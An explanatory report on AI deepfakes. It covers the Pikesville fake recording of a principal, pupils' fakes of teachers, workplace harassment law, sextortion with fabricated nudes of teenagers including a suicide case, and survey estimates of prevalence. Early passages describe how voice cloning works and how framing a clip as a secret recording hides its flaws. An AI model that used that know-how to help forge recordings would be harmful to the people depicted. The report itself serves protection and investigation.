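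The girls' testimony cannot show that a picture harms someone who never learns of it, because all the girls who spoke had found out about the images. Many people would say that making one wrongs her anyway. The maker also cannot promise that she will never find out. The Lancaster boys kept their pictures in a chat with two members, but one message sent to the wrong group exposed them.

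## Fabricated recordings and images of teachers, principals and other workers

Many people believed the fake recording of the Pikesville High School principal for three months. The case is the most detailed public example of how a worker can use AI to frame a superior.

### Cloned voices and secret recordings

To clone a voice, a developer trains a speech model on recordings of many people, so it learns how written words sound and how voices differ. A user then supplies a sample of one person's speech, which the program converts into numbers that describe the voice, including its pitch, accent and timbre. When the user types a sentence, the model uses those numbers to generate the sentence in a similar voice.

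A voice can be cloned from as little as the 30 seconds of audio that Farid mentioned, but the first attempt may not be very good. For *Welcome to Fakesville* (2024), the journalist David Kushner cloned his own voice from samples he found online. He thought the results were middling but improved with effort. Some cloning companies don't check that the speaker has consented.

A forger can hide many of the remaining faults by presenting the clip as a secret recording. Cloned voices tend to have a flat tone, few breaths and odd silences, but listeners expect poor sound from a hidden phone. Without video, nobody can compare the words with the speaker's lips. A short clip also leaves out the rest of the conversation, where an invented story would be more likely to contradict something the listener knows. Some secret recordings have exposed real abuse, so people have good reason to take them seriously.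 Kushner mentions a mother in Australia who caught an abusive teacher with a recorder sewn into her five-year-old's scrunchie.

Poor sound also makes a clip harder to test. A real microphone adds faint electrical noise, and the absence of that noise can reveal a fake. But social media platforms compress uploaded audio, which removes some of the faint detail, and a forger can add background noise to hide what is missing. Short clips give analysts less to measure. Finding signs of AI in a short or poor-quality clip is therefore fairly strong evidence that it is fake, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is genuine.

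### The Pikesville recording

In the summer of 2023 Dazhon Darien became Pikesville's athletic director. He soon fell out with the principal, Eric Eiswert, who reprimanded him for trying to fire a coach without approval. Eiswert then discovered that Darien had authorised a payment of $1,916 to his own roommate, the junior varsity basketball coach, for helping to coach girls' soccer. Kushner reports that neither the players nor the other coaches had seen the roommate on the field. Darien called the payment a mistake. By December Darien knew he was under investigation, and Eiswert had talked to him about not renewing his contract.

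Darien responded by fabricating a recording. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) gives the facts that a prosecutor later read out in court. Darien searched for voice cloning, bought a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation he had with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023. In the finished clip, a voice like Eiswert's complains to an assistant principal about Black students' test results, Black teachers and Jewish parents. It also disparages a colleague called DJ, which was Darien's nickname, so he appeared to be one of the people the principal had insulted.

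At about 10 p.m. on 16 January 2024, Darien and two teachers who were his friends received the clip from an unfamiliar email address, which police later tied to Darien. *Pikesville High athletic director used AI to fake racist recording of principal* (Price, 2024) describes what followed, based on the police's 17-page charging document. One of the teachers, who was also insulted in the clip, emailed it to several media outlets and sent it to a student. She told police she had known the student would spread it quickly. The clip was on social media within about half an hour.

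On 17 January an Instagram account about crime in Baltimore posted the clip to roughly a quarter of a million followers. That afternoon an activist with 900,000 followers on X, whom Eiswert had once taught, wrote that the remarks did not surprise him and that the district should fire Eiswert immediately. The clip also touched on a real achievement gap at the school. Most of the students were Black, and Kushner reports that 40% of the Black students were proficient in tenth-grade English, compared with 80% of the white students. Someone who already suspected the staff of blaming the students could easily take the clip as confirmation.

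Police interviewed Eiswert the same day. He told them he had never said the words, believed someone had used AI and thought Darien was responsible. He was right about both the AI and Darien, but he had an obvious reason to deny the recording. The assistant principal also told detectives that the conversation had never taken place.

By that evening, officers were guarding Eiswert's house because of threats against him and his family. So many angry people called the school's front desk that parents struggled to get through about ordinary matters. *Ex-athletic director framed principal with AI-generated voice, police say* (Griffin and Fenton, 2024) reports that teachers feared hidden recording devices, and that one person took sensitive calls in a car in the parking lot. The clip was fabricated, but their fear had some basis, since Darien did have audio of a private conversation in the principal's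 office.

### What the district knew

According to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*, Eiswert claimed in his later lawsuit that he had raised concerns about Darien with his superiors at Baltimore County Public Schools for several months before the recording appeared, and that they did not act with any urgency. Even without those warnings, the district could have worked out that at least one employee had a grievance against Eiswert, because it was already looking into the payment when the clip appeared.

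The district removed Eiswert from the school immediately. Its superintendent called the comments "deeply disturbing" but said the district had not yet verified the recording. According to Griffin and Fenton, the head of Eiswert's union was the only official to suggest that the clip was AI-generated.

The union says it also gave the district a forensic analysis within 48 hours. According to WMAR, the union described this analysis as proof that the clip was fake. Eiswert's complaint, as quoted by K-12 Dive, is more careful and says experts found that the audio was deceptively compiled and "possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools". The district therefore had a qualified opinion from an interested party, which was reason enough to doubt the clip but did not oblige the district to declare it fake.

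Keeping Eiswert out of the school for a few days was reasonable, given the threats, but the district's conduct over the following months is harder to defend. The complaint says that the district locked him out of his email and refused to tell the public that he had not made the comments, and that the superintendent would say only that she could not confirm the recording was genuine. She could have added, without vouching for him, that Eiswert denied making the comments and that an expert had found signs of manipulation. In March, experts consulted by The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper, called the evidence of AI overwhelming. Even after police cleared Eiswert in late April, the superintendent said he would not return to Pikesville that school year.

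### How investigators traced the clip

Within days, investigators contacted the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver. Its analysts noticed that the clip went suspiciously silent in places, without microphone noise, and that the speaker never seemed to pause for breath. The center's director, Catalin Grigoras, concluded that the clip contained traces of AI-generated content and that someone had later edited it and added background noise. Another analyst thought somebody had joined several recordings together, but agreed that the clip was not a recording of one conversation.

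The tests on this clip were less conclusive than one of the Denver investigators suggested when he told Kushner that it is "impossible to trick the mathematics". His team could not tell which program the maker had used. Every detection method the newspaper's experts tried marked the clip as fake, but they said they could not be completely sure. None of these tests could show who had made the clip.

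Police found that link through the email. Over two months, detectives obtained records from Google, AT&T and T-Mobile. The recovery phone number for the sender's account belonged to Darien, and an internet address connected with the account was registered to his grandmother. The district's network records showed that Darien had used AI chat services on 18 and 19 December and again on 15 January, the day before the email. These visits alone are weak evidence, because chatbots do not clone voices and many teachers use them.

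On 25 April 2024 the county police chief told reporters that police had "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic" (Michigan Public, 2024). Officers arrested Darien that morning as he was boarding a flight to Houston, after the way he had packed a gun in his luggage drew their attention. His phone stayed locked for nine months, and police found the strongest evidence against him, the search for voice cloning and the account on the website, only after they got into it.

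Kushner remarks that Darien hid his identity poorly. If he had used a phone and an email account not linked to him, investigators might have cleared Eiswert without identifying the forger, and the doubt would probably have lasted longer.

### The plea and the lawsuits

The state charged Darien with disrupting school activities, theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. On 28 April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to the misdemeanour of disrupting school activities, accepting that the evidence could convict him but not admitting guilt. In exchange, prosecutors dropped the other charges. They asked for six months in jail, the maximum for the offence, but the judge gave him four because of his apology, according to KVIA. Darien told the court that he "just did what I thought was right". In November 2026 a federal court sentenced him to two decades in prison for sexually exploiting children,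 in a case that did not concern the recording, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

The judge said that a good part of the community would always see Eiswert differently, whether or not he deserved it. Eiswert has been principal of a middle school in the same county since July 2024. He told the court that he was slowly rebuilding his career.

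In January 2025 he sued Darien and two teachers who had shared the clip for defamation, and the district for negligence. He argued in part that the district should never have hired Darien. The Baltimore Banner had found at least 29 false claims in four of Darien's job applications, including claims to degrees from a university where he never graduated. The parties settled in late 2025, so no court decided whether the district should have corrected the record sooner. The Banner reports that the court records did not give the terms and that the district said it could not share them.

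Another lawsuit may raise that question again. In June 2026 the assistant principal in the fake conversation, who does not speak in the clip, sued Darien, the district and several current and former district employees. According to The Banner, she says that people accused her of racism and called for her resignation, and that she received threats. She moved to a job supervising online learning to get out of the public eye, started seeing a therapist and installed security cameras at home. She says that the top search results for her name are still about the clip and that she is afraid of having her voice recorded.

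### Pupils who fake their teachers

Pupils have less to gain from a convincing forgery than Darien did, and some make fakes as jokes, but the person depicted may still have to answer for what the fake shows. High school students in Carmel, New York, made videos in which a middle school principal seemed to use a racial slur and say that he was bringing a machine gun to school. A threat like that could easily have brought armed police to the school. "These kids had no idea where it was going to go," a captain in the sheriff's office told Kushner. The district told parents that it would deal with the students under its code of conduct.

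In 2026, Thomas Michael, who helps to lead child protection at a school in England's West Midlands, found a milder fake video of himself. Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* describes him throwing a bunch of flowers at a wedding, with no woman catching it. The caption implied that he was talking to girls in year 12, who are 16 or 17. Pupils sent requests to the anonymous TikTok account that posted it, and whenever teachers discovered the account, its owner closed it and opened another. Other videos were antisemitic or accused teachers of misconduct. Michael said some colleagues could brush the videos off, but not knowing who was behind them made people wary of what they said and to whom.

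Sexual deepfakes of teachers are much harder to dismiss. In a Teacher Tapp poll reported by Schools Week, 12% of secondary teachers said pupils had targeted a member of staff. *How AI deepfakes are humiliating teachers and pupils in British schools* (Combi, 2026) describes two teachers, under changed names, whose employers reacted very differently. Casey, 29, teaches at a private school where a pupil had put her into a pornographic video. She says the two governors who handled the case seemed to think she had really taken part, and that she had to use her own time and money to prove the video was fake. The boys were suspended for three days, the same punishment as for vaping. She received no apology and is considering leaving teaching.

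Hannah, 27, works at a London school where pupils had circulated explicit fakes of her. Managers called the police and permanently expelled one pupil, and with her agreement the school held assemblies on online ethics and the law. Two interviews are too few to show how schools usually respond, but they do show that an employer can cause further harm by treating the teacher as a suspect.

Combi also describes a friend who faced such an accusation 12 years earlier, without any AI. Pupils were passing round a pornographic film whose actress looked strikingly like their teacher, and they said it was her. The deputy head and the chair of governors came to her house on a Saturday morning and asked her to watch some of it. She proved that she was not the woman in the film, and the school was apologetic and supportive, but she resigned anyway because she could not face working where staff and pupils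 had been discussing it.

South Korean courts and schools have been stricter in some cases. In an Incheon trial, prosecutors sought two to three and a half years in prison for a teenager accused of making and posting sexual deepfakes of five teachers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"I Now Doubt My Students"... Teachers Devastated by Student Deepfake Scandal*. One of the teachers told the court about loving the children more than anyone and now doubting them.

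Even a firm penalty can leave a teacher worried about the pupil. The Asia Business Daily's *Model Student Who Requested Illegal Synthesis Using Teacher's SNS Profile* reports that the authorities transferred a pupil who had asked someone to make a fake from a teacher's profile picture. The teacher was uneasy because the pupil's new school was not far from the teacher's workplace.

### Workplaces outside schools

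A manager's quarrel with a subordinate over money and a contract could happen in almost any workplace, and many office workers now have hours of their speech recorded in meetings. Yet few cases of workers outside schools faking colleagues or managers have become public, and none is as well documented as the Pikesville case. Researchers have polled teachers and students about deepfakes but have rarely polled other workers.

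The small number of known cases does not show that such fakes are rare. The Pikesville case became public because it involved a state school, a viral clip and a criminal charge. A private company that received a fake by email could investigate it quietly and settle with the victim confidentially. If the forger is careful and the employer believes the clip, the target may lose the job and the case will look like an ordinary dismissal. These possibilities are a reason to suspect that there are more cases, but they give no idea how many.

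Employers have legal duties when a fake amounts to harassment. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers harassment based on sex, race, religion and certain other characteristics. An employer is generally liable for harassment by a victim's coworker if it knew or should have known about it and did not act promptly. In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, said in guidance that spreading real or computer-generated intimate images could contribute to a hostile work environment.

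The EEOC rescinded that guidance on 22 January 2026, after a federal judge struck out its portions on transgender workers in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees* (2026). The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that the commission voted two to one to withdraw the whole document, including the passage on intimate images, which had not been in dispute. The EEOC says that the harassment laws are unchanged. A fake nude of a colleague that circulates in an office can therefore still support a claim, but the worker has lost the clearest official statement supporting it.

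In the United Kingdom, the Equality Act 2010 makes employers liable for harassment that employees commit in the course of their work, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Since October 2024, employers have also had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment before anyone complains. The Employment Rights Act 2025 raises this duty to "all reasonable steps" and extends liability to harassment by outsiders such as customers. The government scheduled both changes for October 2026. The extension could matter a lot for a teacher in Casey's position if tribunals treat pupils as outsiders. It is harder to say whether a colleague who makes a fake at home, on a personal phone, is acting in the course of employment.

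Harassment law applies much more readily to a sexual deepfake than to the Pikesville clip. Darien seems to have attacked Eiswert for being his boss, not because of Eiswert's race or sex, which is presumably why the lawsuit relied on defamation and negligence. Many fabricated recordings of managers would raise the same difficulty.

In early 2024 Hong Kong police described how a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup had sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes. The criminals wanted the company's money and had no quarrel with the people they imitated. A company can prevent much of this fraud by calling a number it already has to confirm every large payment. This would not have helped Eiswert, because Darien did not need anyone at the school to follow an instruction.

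### Testing a disputed recording

An employer with a damaging clip has to avoid both punishing someone for words they never said and ignoring a genuine complaint because the accused blames AI. Listening carefully will not settle whether the clip is real. Experts told WMAR in 2025 that people could still catch small glitches and odd changes of speed in cloned speech, but that these signs would disappear as the technology improved. Evidence about where a file came from should stay useful for longer. The checks below are in roughly the order an employer could make them.

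| Check | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Save the earliest copy and list who received it, when and from whom | Where the clip entered circulation; the copy may also keep detail that reposts lose | The first recipient may be the forger, as at Pikesville |
| Ask for the original file and the device that made it | A longer recording with the talk before and after the clip | A whistleblower may fear exposure or have deleted the file |
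| Question separately everyone who seems to take part | Whether the conversation happened, and when and where | All of them may have reason to deny it |
| Compare the content with calendars, door records and known events | That a speaker was elsewhere, or did not yet know something mentioned | A colleague who forges a clip knows most of these details |
| Search work email and network records, within the law | The path of the file and the accounts involved | A personal phone leaves little trace on them |
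| Send the file to two independent forensic analysts, with undisputed recordings of the speaker | Signs of synthesis or splicing | The analysts may disagree, and finding no signs does not make the clip genuine |

At Pikesville, the second check might have been the quickest. Anyone who had secretly recorded a real conversation should have had more of it than the part they shared, or at least been able to say when and where it took place. Nobody came forward. An honest whistleblower might also have stayed silent, so the silence proved little, but it was a reason for the district to wait before treating the words as Eiswert's.

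Checking a recording can take weeks, and the employer usually has to make a statement before then. It can say that it has received a recording, that the person denies the words and that it is having the file examined. Calling the remarks disturbing before anyone has tested the clip encourages people to treat them as real, even if the employer adds that they are unverified. If it takes the person off duty for safety, it can give that reason and leave their email working unless there is evidence to protect. Once it has the result, it should announce it as widely as the accusation spread.

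The same checks protect people with genuine recordings. Someone whose boss harasses them behind a closed door may have no evidence except a phone recording, and the boss can now say that AI made it. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Officials can also accept a claim of fakery too quickly. In 2021 police in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused a cheerleader's mother of making a deepfake video of another girl vaping. Experts who viewed it doubted that it was fake, and prosecutors dropped the deepfake claim before the mother's trial on harassment charges.

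A motive can mislead an investigator in either direction. Darien had a clear reason to want Eiswert gone, and this helped police find him. But an employee in a dispute with a manager is also the person most likely to make a genuine secret recording, because they have the most need of one. An employer that dismisses clips only because they came from someone with a grievance will also dismiss many true complaints. The grievance is a reason to examine the file and its history closely, and so is the manager's denial.

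## Sextortion with fabricated images

A fake nude gives a blackmailer leverage only until other people see it, whereas Darien's recording had to spread to hurt Eiswert. The blackmailer therefore approaches the target in private and pushes for a quick answer. Many targets are teenagers, and many of them tell nobody.

### How the scheme works

The older form of sextortion requires a real picture. FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), a joint investigation with the Associated Press, describes a boy who sent a nude photograph to someone he thought was a young woman. The account belonged to Ayomide, a Nigerian student in his early 20s, who threatened to post the picture to the boy's family, friends and boss unless he paid. A blackmailer with a nudification tool can make the same threat with a fabricated image, even if the boy has never sent anyone a picture.

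| Step | With a real picture | With a fabricated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | Approach people on social media, in games or on dating apps | The same, or pick any clear photograph of a face |
| Get a photograph | Pose as a possible girlfriend and coax a nude out of the target, which takes time and often fails | Copy a profile picture |
| Produce the sexual image | Already done | Make a fake, or merely claim to have one |
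| Show who will see it | Send a list of family and friends | The same |
| Make a demand | Money, gift cards or more images | The same |
| Repeat | Ask for more after each payment | The same, with new fakes if needed |

AI changes little about sextortion except how the blackmailer gets the picture. That used to be the slowest step, and a wary target could stop the scheme there by not replying. *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* (Desai, 2026) cites Cybertip.ca, Canada's tipline for online child exploitation, as saying that offenders increasingly make a fake instead of coaxing the target into sending a picture, often using just a profile picture. Teenagers told the tipline that the source photographs came from Instagram, Telegram, X and Discord, among other places.

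Some blackmailers have always bluffed about having a revealing picture. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes cases in which the first message is a threat from someone who claims to have one already. A boy who had never taken such a picture could dismiss that threat, but he will find this harder when it comes with a picture showing his own face. According to Axios' *How AI is helping scammers target victims in "sextortion" schemes* (2023), the FBI warned about fabricated images in June 2023, after victims, including minors, reported that someone had altered harmless photographs of them into explicit ones.

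Never sending a nude still protects a teenager from people like Ayomide but not from fakes, and some technical remedies have the same limit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, has called for nudity-blocking technology on teenagers' phones. A blocker that stops a boy from taking or sending a nude would have protected the Canadian teenager, but it cannot stop a stranger from making a fake one on another device.

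A fake should be weaker leverage than a real nude, since the target can truthfully deny it, and some targets presumably ignore the message. But a fake costs almost nothing to make, so the scheme can work even if most targets ignore it. Targets also have to imagine explaining the picture to everyone the blackmailer threatens to send it to, all at once. The blackmailer may add pressure with false accusations. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) describes images overlaid with threats, serious criminal allegations and sometimes the child's personal information. A child who gives in to a demand for more images is worse off, because the blackmailer then has a real nude as well as a fake one.

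### Strangers and people the victim knows

Most publicity concerns strangers who want money. Ayomide belongs to a subculture of online scammers known in Nigeria as Yahoo Boys. Some beginners live in "Hustle Kingdoms", shared houses where an experienced scammer trains them and takes a cut of their earnings. Interpol and the nonprofit International Justice Mission told FRONTLINE that the profits are also attracting organised criminal groups in West Africa and Southeast Asia. The nonprofit has traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

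On 4 December 2026 the US Justice Department linked 13 men in Côte d'Ivoire and Nigeria to cases in which American children died, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths* (2026). Ivorian courts have sentenced several of them to 10 or 20 years in prison, while others have yet to stand trial. The schemes reached thousands of victims in six countries. Nigeria's financial crimes agency says they particularly targeted boys aged 13 to 17. In the cases the department described in detail, the blackmailers posed as young women, as Ayomide did. Blackmailers who already work at this scale have the most to gain from tools that fabricate images, because they can then skip the conversation with the victim.

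Partners, former partners and classmates also make such threats, and they often want something other than money. They may want more pictures, or want the victim to stay in a relationship. Some threaten to share intimate pictures from the relationship, but a nudification tool lets a partner who never received any make the same threat. These offenders already know the victim's friends and may see the victim at school the next day. Blocking their account therefore achieves much less than blocking a stranger's, although the police can find them far more easily.

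Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports a survey of 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 from opt-in panels, conducted in November and December 2025. Thorn asked whether anyone had ever threatened to show a sexual image of them, real or fake, to make them do something. Four percent said yes, including 6% of the teenagers and 1% of the younger children. Of these victims, 36% said the person had wanted more sexual images, 16% said money and 14% said staying in or returning to a relationship.

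These percentages come from fewer than 50 victims, so the gap between demands for images and demands for money is about eight children. The changes Thorn lists since its 2023 survey imply the opposite order in that survey, with money at 26% and more images at 23%. The survey shows that money is far from the only demand, but it is not a reliable ranking of the demands.

Thorn found the same rate, 4%, among girls and boys. Yet boys made 98% of the sextortion reports in 2025 to Report Remove, a confidential British helpline that the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline. The helpline may mainly receive reports about strangers who blackmail boys for money, while girls threatened by someone they know go elsewhere or stay silent. Thorn's sample is too small to confirm this, and its respondents are American.

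### How many cases there are, and how many involve AI

The main US count comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports from technology companies and the public. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 and 10,731 in 2022. FRONTLINE reports that NCMEC had received more than 40,000 in 2026 by August. Most of the reports come from companies, so part of the growth may reflect better detection. But the count may also be missing more cases, since NCMEC says offenders are moving conversations more quickly to private and encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing.

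News reports sometimes give much larger numbers. CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes* cites NCMEC for a figure of more than 500,000 sextortion reports in a year, more than ten times NCMEC's count of financial sextortion cases for 2024. The larger figure probably covers every kind of online enticement of children.

The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, covering victims of all ages. People in their twenties made 22,061 of them, about twice as many as people under 20, so this is not only a crime against children. Reported losses averaged roughly $115 per complaint for people under 20 and $2,400 for people over 60. The low average for young people is consistent with offenders asking many people for whatever money they can find quickly.

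In Britain, Report Remove confirmed CSAM in 1,175 reports in 2025. Of these, 394 (34%) involved sextortion, up from 23% in 2024. According to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, the 2026 total has already passed that of 2025. Childline's director, Shaun Friel, sees the rise as partly good news because it also means that more children know about the service and are willing to use it.

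All these totals mix real pictures with fake ones, and nobody has a good count of the fakes. The most direct estimate comes from NCMEC and Thorn, who analysed reports of child sextortion made between 2020 and 2023. Where those reports revealed specific tactics, 11% of victims were blackmailed with images that were "in some way fake or ...", according to CameraForensics' *What is online child sexual extortion (‘sextortion’)?* (2026). That figure includes images edited without AI. The share is probably higher now, because nudification apps have become much easier to find since 2023.

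Newer figures come from Report Remove, which since 2025 has let children say whether they think a picture is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 such reports for 2025, about a fifth of all the reports the helpline processed, and 420 for the first half of 2026. These figures don't directly count sextortion with fabricated images, because the child makes the judgment, "fake" includes older kinds of editing, and not every child who reports a fake is being blackmailed. Some of the increase may also come from more children using the new option.

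The American figures on AI are even less specific. The FBI logged 22,364 complaints with an AI element in 2025, about 2% of its total, but these cover every kind of internet crime. NCMEC had more than 133,000 reports with some link to generative AI that didn't include enough information to determine how the offender had used it. Victims often can't tell either, since a blackmailer has no reason to explain how he made the picture, and a company may see only the threatening messages.

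The evidence therefore indicates that fakes are common in sextortion and probably becoming more so, but it does not establish that they account for most cases or most of the growth since 2022. FRONTLINE's account of Ayomide shows why the older method persists. He learned it from friends, it needs only a phone, and it produces a picture the victim knows is real.

### Photographs on school websites

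In May 2026, child safety experts and Britain's National Crime Agency warned that blackmailers were using children's photographs from school websites and social media accounts to make explicit images, then demanding money not to publish them. They advised schools to remove identifiable pictures of pupils or consider not using them at all, according to IWF's *UK schools should remove pupils’ online photos as AI blackmail threat grows* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

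The advice makes most sense for younger children. Many of them have no public accounts, so the school's page may be the only place where a stranger can find their faces. The page also shows which school they attend, which makes a threat to tell everyone there more convincing. IWF's *‘On-demand premium access’ to children’s suffering as gangs reap profits* reports that children aged seven to ten have contacted the helpline about sextortion. Removing school pictures would also keep them from classmates like the Lancaster boys.

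Teenagers are the main targets, though, and the advice would protect them less. The photographs that Canadian teenagers described to Cybertip.ca came from social and messaging platforms, so they would stay online even if a school deleted its team photos. The school also can't recall copies that people have already saved. Pupils would lose public recognition for a match or a play, and schools would lose a way to show prospective parents what they do. Some parents may also object that schools and children are giving something up while the tools stay on sale.

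The advice is still reasonable, because a school controls its own website and can make the changes in an afternoon. It can also keep much of what it values by using pictures in which no face is clear, leaving out names, and putting other pictures behind a login for parents. But it should not tell families that these steps make pupils safe from fakes, because a child who later receives one may blame something he posted himself.

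### The death of Elijah Heacock

In February 2025 someone sent Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky, a nude picture of himself and demanded $3,000 to keep it from his friends and family. His parents say the picture was AI-generated. His father, John Burnett, said the blackmailer also threatened to harm the family (Forrester, 2025, *Death of Kentucky teen sparks investigation into possible sextortion scheme*). Elijah sent $50, according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database. The blackmailer replied, "This is not enough." Elijah died by suicide on 28 February.

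Local and federal investigators told the family he might have been the target of sextortion. His parents had never heard the term. His mother regularly checked his phone, but the messages came at night. "They don't need the photos to be real," Burnett told CBS News. The family has since campaigned for better protection and supported a Kentucky bill to make sextortion a felony.

Suicide rarely has a single cause, and most of the deaths that investigators have linked to sextortion probably involved real pictures. The FBI has linked at least 20 suicides to financial sextortion between October 2021 and March 2023. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst, has counted more than 60 worldwide among under-18s since the end of 2021. A survey by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University found that sextorted teenagers were nine times more likely to attempt suicide.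 The survey can't show how much of the difference the blackmail caused, since blackmailers may succeed more often with young people who are already isolated or unhappy.

Elijah's case suggests that parents should not rely on spotting the messages themselves. It would help more if a child knew beforehand that strangers send fakes like this to many people, and that he could wake his parents at any hour without getting into trouble.

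### What victims can do

NCMEC tells children to get help from a parent, another adult or a helpline before deciding whether to pay or comply. Telling someone also weakens the threat, which relies partly on the child's fear that a parent will find out. NCMEC adds that the blackmailer is to blame, even if the child made a choice he regrets. A child threatened with a fake may not have made any such choice, but he may still feel ashamed and expect nobody to believe him. In the United States anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any time, and children in Britain can contact Childline.

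NewsNation's *FBI reports ‘explosion’ of boys being extorted online* repeats the standard advice to block the blackmailer but not delete the profile or messages, because police may need them. This advice works when the blackmailer is a stranger, but if it is a classmate or former partner, keeping the messages matters more than blocking, and the victim will usually need the school or the police to step in.

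Two free services, NCMEC's Take It Down and Britain's Report Remove, try to stop pictures from spreading. Take It Down is separate from the similarly named federal law on platforms' removal duties. Each service can turn a picture into a digital fingerprint before the blackmailer has posted anything, and participating companies use this code to recognise and block copies. Fingerprints generally can't stop a picture sent through an encrypted chat, and a newly made fake has a different fingerprint from the last one. The services are still worth using because they make the pictures the blackmailer has already sent harder to post.

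Paying seems to help very little. NCMEC says that cooperating or paying "rarely stops blackmail". The Canadian boy sent Ayomide $500 and asked whether they were done. The reply was "Not just yet." Elijah sent $50 and received a demand for more. NCMEC's evidence comes from people who reported a crime, and victims whose blackmailers disappeared after being paid have less reason to report it, so nobody can say exactly how often payment works. Refusing is also risky. The FBI said in 2023 that altered pictures had ended up on social media and pornographic websites.

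A blackmailer who gets paid learns that the target is frightened and has money, while the target gets only a promise. If the picture is real, he can offer to delete it, though the target can't check that he has. If it is fake, deleting it does almost nothing to protect the target, because the profile picture it was made from is still there and he can make another fake in seconds.

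## How common it is, and why the surveys disagree

Helplines and police forces can count only reported cases, so researchers use surveys to estimate how many people have had a sexual deepfake made of them. The share of American teenagers who say this has happened to them ranges from 4% to 36%, depending on the survey.

### The estimates

The highest figures come from *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), a January 2025 survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these teenagers, 55.3% had used a nudification tool to make at least one naked image, and 36.3% said someone had made a naked AI image of them without their permission.

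Thorn has asked about the same thing twice and found far lower rates. Its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 6% of 724 teenagers knew of a deepfake nude that someone had made of them. A year later, Thorn asked 657 teenagers the same question in the survey that also covered sextortion, and 4% said yes. In that survey, 2% said they had made such an image of somebody else.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about media, surveyed 1,314 teenagers for *Pornography and Sexual Content* (2026) and found that 8% had made AI sexual content. That figure falls between those above.

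For other countries, the main source is UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), which gives early results from a study with Interpol and ECPAT, a network of groups that fight child sexual exploitation. It estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in a single year. Researchers have studied adults less. The largest survey of adults, by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues in 2024, covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims.

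| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | January 2025 | 557 US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever used a nudification tool to make a naked image, including of oneself | 55.3% |
| Steel | January 2025 | The same | Ever had a naked AI image made of them without permission | 36.3% |
| Thorn | September–October 2024 | 724 US teenagers, 13–17 | Anyone ever made a deepfake nude of them, to their knowledge | 6% |
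| Thorn | November–December 2025 | 657 US teenagers, 13–17 | The same | 4% |
| Thorn | November–December 2025 | The same | Ever made a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |
| Common Sense Media | November–December 2025 | 1,314 US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever made AI nudes or sexual content, including of fictional people | 8% |
| UNICEF | Published February 2026 | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | Own pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year | Up to 4%; 1.2 million children in all |
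| Umbach and colleagues | Published 2024 | More than 16,000 adults in ten countries | Ever a victim of a sexual deepfake | 2.2% |

### What each question counts

Steel's 55.3% includes teenagers who made fake nudes only of themselves, so it does not mean that most American teenagers have made them of other people. In the same survey, 55% had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves. Thorn asked only about images of someone else, so its 2% and Steel's 55.3% measure different things.

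Even if the 55% figure refers to teenagers' images of themselves, it is hard to believe. Steel found that 44% of the teenagers had shared a nudified picture of themselves, but in Thorn's 2024 survey only 13% of teenagers had ever shared a sexual photo or video of themselves, real or otherwise. Only 8% in Thorn's survey personally knew anyone who had made a deepfake nude of themselves while under 18. If more than half of all teenagers had made one, far more than 8% should know someone who had.

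The gap between Common Sense Media's 8% and Thorn's 2% is easier to explain, because different definitions can account for much of it. Thorn asked about realistic nudes of a real person other than the respondent. Common Sense Media counted any sexual content made with AI, including images of people in suggestive clothing and of characters from books, films or games. The date and method can't account for much of the gap, since the same research firm, Burson, ran both surveys in overlapping weeks.

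Common Sense Media asked the 231 teenagers who had made such content, or knew someone who had, whom it showed. About half (51%) mentioned fictional characters, and 63% mentioned themselves or people they knew. If the makers answered in the same proportions as the whole group, roughly 5% of all teenagers have made AI sexual content of themselves or someone they know. Excluding teenagers who made images only of themselves, or whose images were suggestive but not nude, would bring the figure closer to Thorn's.

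The same survey also gives an indirect estimate of how many teenagers are victims. Of the 586 who had seen AI sexual content, 11% had seen some that showed themselves, which is about 5% of the whole sample. This fits well with Thorn's 4% and 6%, although it includes teenagers who made the image of themselves and leaves out victims who know about an image but have never seen it.

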